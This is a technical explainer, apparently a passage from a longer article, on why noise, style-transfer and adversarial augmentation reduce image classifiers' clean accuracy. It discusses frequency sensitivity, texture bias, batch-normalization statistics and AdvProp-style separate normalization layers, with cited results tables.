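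Those figures don't measure how much the detail adds to the rest of the picture. A milder low-pass filter gives a better estimate. When Yin and colleagues trained networks with such a filter built into the front, clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on ImageNet. These networks had learned from filtered pictures, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the drop. Training on noise lowered clean accuracy by less, 2.6 and 2.0 points respectively. If noise-trained networks do neglect the detail that a low-pass filter removes, that neglect could account for their entire drop in clean accuracy.

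The table gives the percentage accuracy of these networks and of another with a high-pass filter at the front. Shot noise is grain that varies with brightness.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
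| CIFAR-10, contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet, shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet, fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| ImageNet, contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

### What noise-trained networks respond to

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies affect a network by adding one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same total strength, and recording the error rate. They plotted the error for every frequency and direction as a Fourier heat map. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on noisy images made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the very lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

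When Yin and colleagues replaced the single waves with random noise confined to a band of frequencies, the difference between the networks was large at low frequencies. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the noise-trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

Training with noise can make a network more sensitive to coarse disturbances by shifting its reliance from fine patterns to coarse ones. Shrinking the weights on fine detail does not explain this by itself, and in the linear model above no weight grows, because the inputs are uncorrelated. In real pictures, coarse and fine patterns often carry the same information. Suppose a coarse pattern shows the correct answer at full strength and a fine pattern shows it at a tenth of that strength. Without noise, a linear model can divide its reliance between them in any way. With equal noise on both, the best solution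 draws 99% of its prediction from the coarse pattern. A network that has shifted in this way is more vulnerable to disturbances of the coarse pattern, but it loses little on clean pictures because the fine pattern was redundant.

Fog and reduced contrast disturb mainly low frequencies, and noise training makes a network worse at classifying images with either. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on foggy images and by 25 on low-contrast images. The drop in accuracy grows with severity. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that noise training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5% in the lightest fog and from 76.6% to 38.0% in the heaviest. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

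On ImageNet, the harm depends on whether the corrupted images have been JPEG-compressed. When Ford and colleagues applied heavy fog in memory, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6%. On the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 40.3%, and in light fog the noise-trained network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Compression adds faint errors of its own, and noise training probably offsets part of the harm by helping the network handle them.

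If noise training lowers accuracy in fog because the network loses fine detail, a low-pass filter should lower it too, and it does on both datasets. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter raised accuracy in fog by 7 points. But something besides missing detail must also contribute, because on CIFAR-10 the noise-trained network was 10 points less accurate in fog than the network with the low-pass filter, even though the noise-trained network was more accurate on clean pictures.

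Yin and colleagues found a more direct exception by training a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural pictures concentrate their information in low frequencies. Another possibility is that fog and low contrast make every pattern in a picture fainter, and a network trained on noise has learned to treat faint patterns as noise at any frequency. That would also explain why the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network did worse in fog than the low-pass one.

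In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies to which a model is most sensitive depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the model's input gradient, which is the slope of its output with respect to each pixel.

### Less detail with higher accuracy

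A heat map records how a network responds to a disturbance added to a picture, so it cannot show whether the network uses fine detail in clean pictures. A more direct test is to remove that detail from clean pictures and measure how accuracy changes.

In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) applied a low-pass filter to 500 CIFAR-10 test images and widened it to let through progressively finer detail. A network trained with RandAugment reached its best accuracy with much less high-frequency information than a network trained without augmentation. With 500 images, each accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test could miss a small remaining benefit from the finest detail.

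RandAugment also raised the clean accuracy of this type of network, from 93.8% with only mirroring and cropping to 95.8%, so a network can depend less on fine detail and still become more accurate on clean images. Some of the detail that an ordinary network uses may be peculiar to its training pictures, and ignoring that detail would reduce overfitting. Merchant and colleagues also trained a third network on both strongly and weakly altered pictures. Its use of detail fell between that of the other two, and it was the most accurate, at 96.3%. They suggest that better use of high frequencies could explain the higher accuracy. The test did not include a network trained on noise, so it provides only indirect evidence about noise training.

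For noise, the best evidence that stronger augmentation lowers clean accuracy more comes from Ford and colleagues, who trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise. They measured accuracy on clean training and test images. The last column is the difference between the two.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Gap (points) |
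|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 14.7 |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 13.5 |
| 0.6 | 86.1% | 73.3% | 12.8 |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 12.2 |

At the highest noise level, training accuracy was 6.9 points lower than without noise, and the gap between training and test accuracy was 3.4 points narrower, which leaves a cost of 3.5 points. Noise reduced overfitting, but it harmed the fit to clean pictures about twice as much. The cost rose steadily with the noise level, as the linear formula predicts, since stronger noise affects patterns that weaker noise does not. Too little model capacity or training time could also produce these results.

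Limited network capacity is a less likely cause of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues trained a large network on that dataset with noise of standard deviation 0.15, and it still classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly. Yin and colleagues used the same architecture with weaker noise, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Their network almost certainly fitted its training set too, so the drop must have come from how it generalized to new images. Lost detail could cause this, because a network can memorize every training image and still extract less useful patterns from new ones.

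### Removing texture with style transfer

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether style transfer removes useful local information by using BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which only a small patch of the image, called the receptive field, can influence each unit. A BagNet with a 9-by-9-pixel receptive field can recognize a scrap of fur but cannot relate an animal's ears to its legs.

The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the network's five most probable ones.

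| Receptive field | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

An architecture restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reaches 70% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, so local cues carry a great deal of information. On stylized pictures, the same architecture reaches only 10%. The unrestricted network loses far less accuracy because it can still combine distant parts of the picture into a shape. Style transfer therefore removes local cues but leaves much of the larger structure.

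The last column isolates how unreliable training cues lead to errors on clean pictures. The smallest BagNet scored 10.9% on clean photographs after stylized training and 70.0% after ordinary training. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, with all their local detail intact, but the version trained on stylized images had no way to learn what that detail meant.

The full ResNet-50 reached 60.18% top-1 accuracy on clean ImageNet when trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, almost 16 points below the 76.13% it reached after ordinary training. This is an extreme case, since the network never saw a clean photograph in training. The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because Geirhos and colleagues trained the stylized network themselves for 60 epochs but took the ordinary one ready-trained from a software library. Style transfer can also blur or distort outlines, and the statistics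 stored in the network's normalization layers came from stylized pictures. Lost texture probably accounts for much of the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Losing texture is different from losing high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on stylized pictures withstood almost every distortion they tested better than an ordinary network did, except for blur, which removes high frequencies. They suggest that paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Noise training and stylized training can therefore both lower clean accuracy even though they reduce a network's reliance on different image features.

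### Texture or local shape

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary networks depend on texture. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% of ResNet-50's matched the shape, compared with 96% of people's. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the network's figure to 81%.

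Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues shows which cue stands out more, not which one the network needs. The borrowed textures also contained pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of cue at a time in 800 pictures from 16 broad categories and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept.

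When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the surfaces in each picture with a filter that preserved most edges, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which mainly disrupts the overall outline. With a 6 by 6 grid, which destroys local shape such as the form of an eye or a wheel, it kept only 28%. By this measure, the network depended much more on local shape than on texture.

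This weakens the claim that texture dominates, but texture still matters. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, yet accuracy fell by a fifth. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network had trained only on ordinary images and smoothed ones were unfamiliar. The BagNet result also still holds, but it concerns fine detail rather than texture alone, because patches of 9 by 9 pixels also contain small edges and corners. Style transfer disturbs these as well as texture.

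Newer networks depend less on either kind of local cue. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 87% of its accuracy without texture and 62% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 93% and 65%. An augmentation that damages local cues should therefore reduce the accuracy of such networks less, though Burgert and colleagues did not test this. Smoothing caused substantial losses on all five of their satellite and aerial datasets, where surface pattern often distinguishes types of land. Style transfer may therefore be a worse choice for these images than for photographs of objects.

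Training on ordinary corruptions also shifts networks away from texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), adding blur to a recipe that already distorted colours raised the share of choices based on shape rather than texture from 25.8% to 30.7%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 76.9% to 76.8%. Then adding Gaussian noise raised the share to 36.1% and lowered accuracy to 75.9%. Across the paper's experiments, networks that favoured shape more tended to be less accurate on ImageNet, but the blur result shows that shape preference can increase with almost no loss of accuracy.

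### Using detail only when it is reliable

A sufficiently flexible network could avoid most of this loss of clean accuracy by using fine detail in clean images and ignoring it in noisy ones. The linear model cannot do this because it applies the same weight to fine detail in both. A deep network can process an image differently when it detects noise, which is easy in a smooth area such as clear sky. Unreliable detail therefore does not have to reduce clean accuracy by itself, except where noise is so faint that it looks like real texture.

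A network can learn this behaviour only if it improves performance on the training pictures. Stylized-ImageNet has no intact textures, so training on it alone gives even a very flexible network no examples from which to learn what they mean. Adding clean photographs to the training set recovers most of the lost accuracy. Training with noise is an intermediate case. When the standard deviation of the noise varies uniformly between 0 and 0.4, it is below 0.01 in only one training picture in 40, so the network has few nearly clean examples from which to learn that the finest detail is reliable.

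## Mismatched batch-normalization statistics

A network may learn useful features for clean pictures and still misclassify them, because its batch-normalization layers rescale those features by the wrong amounts. This explanation matters in practice because, if the running statistics were the whole problem, a few batches of clean images would be enough to correct them, with no retraining. The argument has four steps:

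1. Clean and augmented images produce different means and variances in the network's channels.
2. A batch-normalization layer stores one running mean and one running variance per channel, so training on both kinds of image leaves it with a blend.
3. At test time the layer normalizes clean images with the blend, which puts them off centre and changes their spread.
4. Later layers receive values that do not suit them, and the network misclassifies some clean images.

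### The mean and variance of a blend

Take one channel, and let $p$ be the share of its values that come from clean images. The clean values have mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the augmented values have mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$. The mean of the blend is the weighted average

$$\mu = p\,\mu_c + (1-p)\,\mu_a.$$

A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The squares of the clean values average $\sigma_c^2+\mu_c^2$, and those of the augmented values average $\sigma_a^2+\mu_a^2$. Combining them and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives

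$$\sigma^2 = p\,\sigma_c^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_a^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2.$$

The last term is extra spread that comes from the distance between the two means.

Suppose the clean activations have mean 0 and variance 1, the augmented activations have mean 1 and variance 4, and there are equal numbers of each. The mixture then has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 + 2 + 0.25 = 2.75, so its standard deviation is 1.66. After the layer subtracts 0.5 and divides by 1.66, the clean activations have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, instead of 0 and 1. The augmented activations have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21.

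These shifts can matter because many networks, including ResNets, set negative values to zero after normalizing. If the clean values follow a bell curve and the layer's scale and shift are 1 and 0, half of the values would be positive after normalizing with the correct statistics. With the blended statistics, only 31% are positive, and the channel's average output falls from 0.40 to 0.12. The distortion is smaller when more of the values come from clean images. At a 90% clean share, the normalized clean values would have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.85.

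### Two kinds of mismatch

If every training image is augmented, the running statistics describe only augmented images. In the example, the layer stores a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so values from clean test images reach the later layers with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas during training those layers always received values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

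If each batch contains both clean and augmented images, the layer normalizes clean images with blended statistics in both training and testing, so the later layers learn from clean values centred at −0.30. However, the layer must use one set of statistics, one scale and one shift for both kinds of image. To return the clean values to mean 0 and variance 1, it would need a scale of 1.66 and a shift of 0.5, while the augmented values would need 0.83 and −0.25. Other weights in a deep network may compensate, so a poor fit in one layer need not lower accuracy.

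The order of training matters too. Wiemann and colleagues alternated whole epochs of clean and noisy images. With this schedule, a batch-normalization layer would normalize each kind of image with its own batch statistics during training but with stored averages at test time. With $\lambda = 0.9$ in the update rule, batches more than 50 steps old make up only about 0.5% of the stored averages, so the averages would reflect whichever kind of image came last. If training ended on noisy images, the layer would normalize clean test images with statistics from noisy ones.

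### How far the statistics differ

The best-known measurements come from research on adversarial attacks. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images, with a separate set of batch-normalization layers for each kind. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. In 20 randomly chosen channels, the running means and variances differed clearly between the two sets, with larger values for adversarial images. With the same convolutional filters, the network scored 79.3% on clean images when it used the clean layers and 64.4% when it used the adversarial ones.

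In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that the comparison changes two things at once. Besides keeping its own statistics, each set of layers learns its own scale and shift, which alter the values that reach the next normalization layer. When Zhang and colleagues passed both kinds of image through the same scale and shift parameters in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and recomputed the statistics, the gap almost disappeared. A large gap remained when they passed the same images through the two different sets of parameters.

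Much of the difference that Xie and Yuille measured may therefore come from the learned parameters. The CIFAR-10 result does not establish this for ImageNet, however, because Xie and Yuille expected a smaller gap on simpler datasets and with weaker attacks.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared these statistics more directly for ordinary corruptions. They passed batches of clean and noisy ImageNet pictures through a standard ResNet-50 and recorded one layer's statistics. Two clean batches had similar statistics even when they showed different pictures, and so did two noisy batches. The statistics of a clean batch and a noisy one differed more, even when both showed the same pictures.

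Zhang and colleagues found that random noise shifted the statistics of a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images about as much as an attack of the same size did. That noise was weak, at 16/255 (about 0.06) of the brightness range, whereas noise training on ImageNet uses standard deviations of up to 0.4. Both noise measurements also come from networks trained on clean images. A network trained on noise may learn features whose averages change less when noise is present, which would shrink the gap between clean and noisy statistics that the explanation depends on.

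### Re-estimating the statistics

Replacing the running statistics can improve accuracy on corrupted images without changing any learned weights. Benz and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images and computed new means and variances from 32 unlabelled images with the same corruption as the test images. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reports improvements across 25 network architectures. Networks trained on altered images also improved when each estimate of the batch-normalization statistics used thousands of images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C for versions of ResNet-50.

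| Training | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 45.2% | 53.1% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 64.5% |

The gains depend on fitting the statistics to one corruption at a time. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, replacing the clean-image statistics with a single set re-estimated on the mixture lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

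More accurate statistics do not always improve accuracy. Benz and colleagues found that correcting only the variance lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 34.2%, and correcting only the mean lowered it to 37.2%. But on CIFAR-10-C, correcting only the variance worked better than correcting both for ResNet-20, a small network. Estimating the statistics from too few images can also reduce accuracy. With 32 images, the ResNet-20's accuracy on brightened images fell from 90.4% to 82.6%, probably because the stored statistics already suited those images and the new estimate was less precise.

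The position of the corrected layers also matters. On CIFAR-10-C, correcting only the first third of a ResNet-50's layers raised accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, while correcting only the last third raised it to 74.5%. Similarly, when Vaish and colleagues gave frequency-augmented images their own normalization layers, the learned parameters of the two sets of layers differed most near the input.

Schneider and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they gave networks trained on clean images the statistics of corrupted images and tested them on clean ones. The further the new statistics were from those of clean images, the more errors the networks made. Mismatched statistics can therefore lower clean accuracy even when the learned weights stay the same.

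The same shift may partly explain why augmentation improves robustness. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) describes an experiment that replaced the statistics of a clean-trained CIFAR-10 network with those of augmented images. It concludes that these statistics are an important part of why an augmentation suits a given corruption. Moving them towards those of corrupted images would improve accuracy on corrupted images and reduce it on clean ones.

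In these experiments, the weights still came from training on clean images. A direct test of what causes the drop in clean accuracy would be to train a network only on corrupted images, then re-estimate its running statistics on clean images and change nothing else. If the running statistics caused the entire drop, clean accuracy would return to that of a network trained on clean images.

The same test could mislead after training on mixed batches. The later layers would have learned to use clean values centred at −0.30, and re-estimation would move those values to 0. Zhang and colleagues showed how much accuracy can drop when the statistics do not match the weights. In a network trained with separate batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, they replaced the running statistics of the adversarial layers with those of the clean layers. Accuracy under attack fell from 51.3%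 to 17.1%. It was 51.8% when they instead computed the statistics by passing clean images through the adversarial layers. The statistics had to match the layer's own scale and shift, but it hardly mattered whether they came from clean or adversarial images.

Xie and Yuille came close to running the direct test, using adversarial images. Their ResNet-152 reached 62.3% clean accuracy after training only on adversarial images, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. They then fine-tuned just the batch-normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs, which raised clean accuracy to 73%. This recovered 10.7 of the 16.6 points lost without changing the convolutional filters. The remaining 5.9-point loss is consistent with the filters having lost useful detail, though longer fine-tuning might have recovered some of it.

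It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the statistics, because fine-tuning can also change the scale and shift parameters, which can have a large effect by themselves. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) took a ResNet-18 with group normalization and fine-tuned only its scale and shift parameters on blurred images. Accuracy on such images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Group normalization calculates a mean and variance for each image separately and stores neither, so running statistics could not have contributed to the gain.

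### Networks without batch normalization

If a network that stores no running statistics also loses clean accuracy, those statistics cannot be the whole cause. Vision transformers, which split an image into small patches and process them together, provide one test. They normally use layer normalization, which calculates its mean and variance afresh for every image. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a large vision transformer on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 82.64% after training on clean images and 76.88% after training only on adversarial ones, a drop of 5.8 points.

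Training on clean and adversarial images together gave a clean accuracy of 82.37%, a drop of only 0.3 points. But the same network scored 0% under attack, so it had not learned to classify adversarial images in general. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for blaming batch normalization, since we can't infer much from it about how much clean accuracy a network would lose by learning to classify them.

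Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they trained several networks on clean and adversarial images together. None of the networks in the table stores running statistics. Instance normalization works on each channel of each image separately. The third column gives the higher of the two clean accuracies that result when clean and adversarial images each have their own scale and shift. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks.

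| Network and normalization | Clean accuracy, all parameters shared | Clean accuracy, separate scale and shift | Accuracy under attack, all parameters shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer | 75.12% | 88.41% | 11.80% |
| ResNet, group | 81.85% | 91.82% | 14.50% |
| ResNet, instance | 92.55% | 92.35% | 1.20% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 92.21% | 91.60% | 1.84% |

The two networks that kept some accuracy under attack had clean accuracy 10 and 13 points lower than with separate parameters. The two that lost almost no clean accuracy had almost no defence against attack. Sharing parameters seems to lower clean accuracy mainly when the network has learned to classify altered images. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a conflict between two tasks rather than between two sets of statistics.

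Xie and Yuille's results agree. They replaced batch normalization with group normalization in their ResNet-152 and trained it on both clean and adversarial images. The network resisted attacks about as well as one trained only on adversarial images, but its clean accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network used batch normalization, so the comparison is not fully matched, but an 11-point difference is too large to dismiss.

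There is some evidence that batch normalization contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues cite work in which removing it from a ResNet helped preserve clean accuracy during adversarial training, although the network was then less resistant to strong attacks.

Ordinary corruptions may create less conflict than adversarial images. Mummadi and colleagues trained a group-normalized ResNet-18 on stylized images from 20 ImageNet categories for 75 epochs, then on equal numbers of stylized and clean images for another 75. Its clean accuracy was about 87%, the same as that of a network trained on clean images for 100 epochs. With only 1,000 validation images, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so this comparison could miss a small drop in accuracy. The longer training may also have offset a drop.

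Mummadi and colleagues did see clean accuracy fall when they mixed clean photographs with more extreme pictures, either edge maps, which show only outlines, or stylized edge maps. To prevent this, they multiplied the training loss on those pictures by 0.01. Since group normalization stores no averages, the harm must have come through the learned weights.

The explanation could still hold if networks without batch normalization suffer from the same shift. Schneider and colleagues argue that corrupted images do change the typical values inside these networks, but that the weights absorb the difference. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with group normalization had an mCE of 72.4, while the batch-normalized version scored 76.7 with its stored statistics and 62.2 after re-estimation. The network without batch normalization was therefore still sensitive to corruption, and it lacked an easy means of correction.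 But if the fault lies in its weights, running statistics are not the cause, and re-estimating them cannot fix it.

If the clean-accuracy cost comes from sharing one set of running batch-normalization statistics, then storing separate means and variances for clean and augmented images should remove it, even when both kinds of image share every learned weight, including the scale and shift. AdvProp, a training method that gives adversarial images their own normalization layers, cannot test this because it separates the scale and shift too. Merchant and colleagues separated only the statistics and found no gain in clean accuracy.

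## Separate normalization layers for augmented images

Separate normalization layers for clean and corrupted images let a network train on both without mixing their statistics. Both kinds of image still share the convolutional filters, which hold nearly all the weights. In one well-known experiment, this method turned a loss of clean accuracy into a small gain, though later tests showed that separate running statistics were not essential to the effect.

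### How the method works

A training step goes as follows:

1. The program makes two versions of a batch of images, one clean or lightly altered and the other strongly augmented.
2. It passes the clean version through the network using the main normalization layers. It passes the augmented version through the same filters using the auxiliary normalization layers.
3. It calculates a loss for each version and averages the two.
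4. It adjusts the shared filters to lower the average. Each set of normalization layers learns its scale and shift, and records its running statistics, from its own images only.

If $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, and $\phi_{\text{main}}$ and $\phi_{\text{aux}}$ for the two sets of normalization layers, the loss for an image $x$ and its augmented version $\tilde{x}$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi_{\text{main}}) + \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x};\theta,\phi_{\text{aux}})\right].$$

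After training, the program discards the auxiliary layers and classifies every image with the main ones. The finished network is therefore no larger or slower than an ordinary one, but each training step processes twice as many images.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this procedure as AdvProp. Earlier work had kept separate statistics for images from different sources, but AdvProp used separate layers to improve accuracy on clean images. Its augmented images were adversarial rather than corrupted. Each training iteration creates them by attacking the network with the auxiliary layers in place, changing each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps.

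An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on ImageNet. Training on clean and adversarial images with one shared set of normalization layers lowered this by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses separate layers, raised it by 0.4. Both methods trained on the same two kinds of image, so the 3.6-point difference is good evidence that the separate layers helped. They may help less with noise or style transfer, because adversarial images may conflict more with clean ones.

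### Ordinary augmentations

Merchant and colleagues tested the method on ordinary augmentations in 2020. They trained WideResNet-28-2, a 28-layer network with twice the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. RandAugment images went through the auxiliary normalization layers, and the images for the main ones varied from run to run. The baseline network, trained only on RandAugment images with a single set of normalization layers, scored 95.8%.

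The middle column of the table shows how much accuracy a network trained on clean images loses when tested on images altered in the same way as the main-layer images. This measures how unfamiliar the main-layer images are. Cutout blanks out a square patch of the image and is used here in addition to mirroring and cropping.

| Images in the main layers | Unfamiliarity (points lost) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
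|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Mirrored | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Mirrored and cropped | 2.7 | +0.1 |
| AugMix | 12.7 | +0.3 |
| Cutout | 16.1 | +0.5 |
| RandAugment | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.7 | −0.3 |

Unaltered images were the worst choice for the main layers, although their statistics best match those of the test images. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted, since the main layers received the same 50,000 images in every epoch. Cutout worked best, even though its images are much less familiar to a clean-trained network than mirrored ones. The main layers seem to need images that vary but still resemble the test images in most respects.

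In most of their AdvProp experiments, Xie and colleagues also altered the "clean" images with AutoAugment, a set of rotations, colour changes and similar operations chosen by an automatic search.

With Cutout in the main layers and RandAugment in the auxiliary ones, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 78.3% to 79.2%. WideResNet-28-10, a version of the network with five times as many channels, gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet improved from 77.6% to 77.9%. The baseline in each case was a network trained with RandAugment, which was already more accurate than one trained with only mirroring and cropping.

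Merchant and colleagues then tried other augmentations in the auxiliary layers, keeping Cutout in the main ones. These are the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Augmentation | Single set of layers, no added Cutout batch | Separate layers, with Cutout in the main ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| AugMix | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 96.3% |

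Accuracy improved most for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The same network scores 93.8% with only mirroring and cropping. Noise training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points from that baseline, while the new method raised it by 1.4. But the improved network had also trained on Cutout images, and Cutout alone reaches 94.9%, so adding the noisy images gained only 0.3 points.

The comparison for noise also changes two things at once, adding both Cutout images and separate layers. We can't tell how much of the two-point rise came from the separate layers without a run that puts noisy and Cutout images through one shared set of layers.

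### Which part of the layer matters

For RandAugment, Merchant and colleagues did run that comparison, adding one component at a time:

| Training images | Separate for each version | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One RandAugment version | – | 95.8% |
| Two RandAugment versions | Nothing | 95.8% |
| Two RandAugment versions | Running statistics, scale and shift | 95.8% |
| RandAugment and Cutout versions | Nothing | 96.1% |
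| RandAugment and Cutout versions | Running statistics | 96.1% |
| RandAugment and Cutout versions | Running statistics, scale and shift | 96.3% |

Adding lightly altered images to the training data produced 0.3 points of the 0.5-point gain. Separate running statistics added nothing. The other 0.2 points appeared only when each kind of image also had its own scale and shift. This effect is small, since 0.2 points is 20 images in a test set of 10,000, and Merchant and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.1 points for the final figure.

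The result is evidence that the running statistics do not cause the loss of clean accuracy, but RandAugment was a mild test. It had raised this network's clean accuracy by two points, so there was no overall loss for separate statistics to reverse. Its rotations and colour changes may also shift the statistics less than heavy noise does. A harder test would repeat the comparison with strong noise on ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues measured a loss of about two points.

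The table also lacks one combination, in which both kinds of image share running statistics but have their own scale and shift. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) included it in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, using the main layers for mirrored and cropped images and the auxiliary layers for AutoAugment images. They also generated an attack on each image and added a consistency loss, which penalizes the network for predicting differently on different versions of the same image.

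| Separate for each kind of image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.08% | 53.86% |
| Running statistics | 88.61% | 56.91% |
| Scale and shift | 88.86% | 57.01% |
| Both | 88.90% | 57.22% |

Separating either component improved accuracy under attack by about three points, and separating both improved it only slightly more. Clean accuracy hardly changed and was highest with everything shared.

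The consistency loss may explain why clean accuracy changed so little. In related runs with a ResNet-18, Addepalli and colleagues trained on three AutoAugment versions of each image. Without the consistency loss, clean accuracy was 75.64% with shared layers and 85.31% with separate ones. With the loss, it was about 86.7% for both shared and separate layers. In this setting, the consistency loss alone protected clean accuracy, although separate layers still improved accuracy under attack by 8 points.

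Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. When both kinds of image used the same normalization layers, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero by the end of training. When they shared running statistics but had separate scale and shift parameters, accuracy under attack was more than 34%, matching a network with fully separate normalization layers. Separate scale and shift parameters also worked with layer normalization and group normalization, which don't store running statistics.

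A short rearrangement shows why either component can be enough. At test time, the running statistics are fixed, so a batch-normalization layer simply multiplies each channel by one number and adds another. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$,

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Two normalization layers transform a channel differently even if they differ only in their running statistics or only in their scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Only the scale and shift can be trained to lower the loss.

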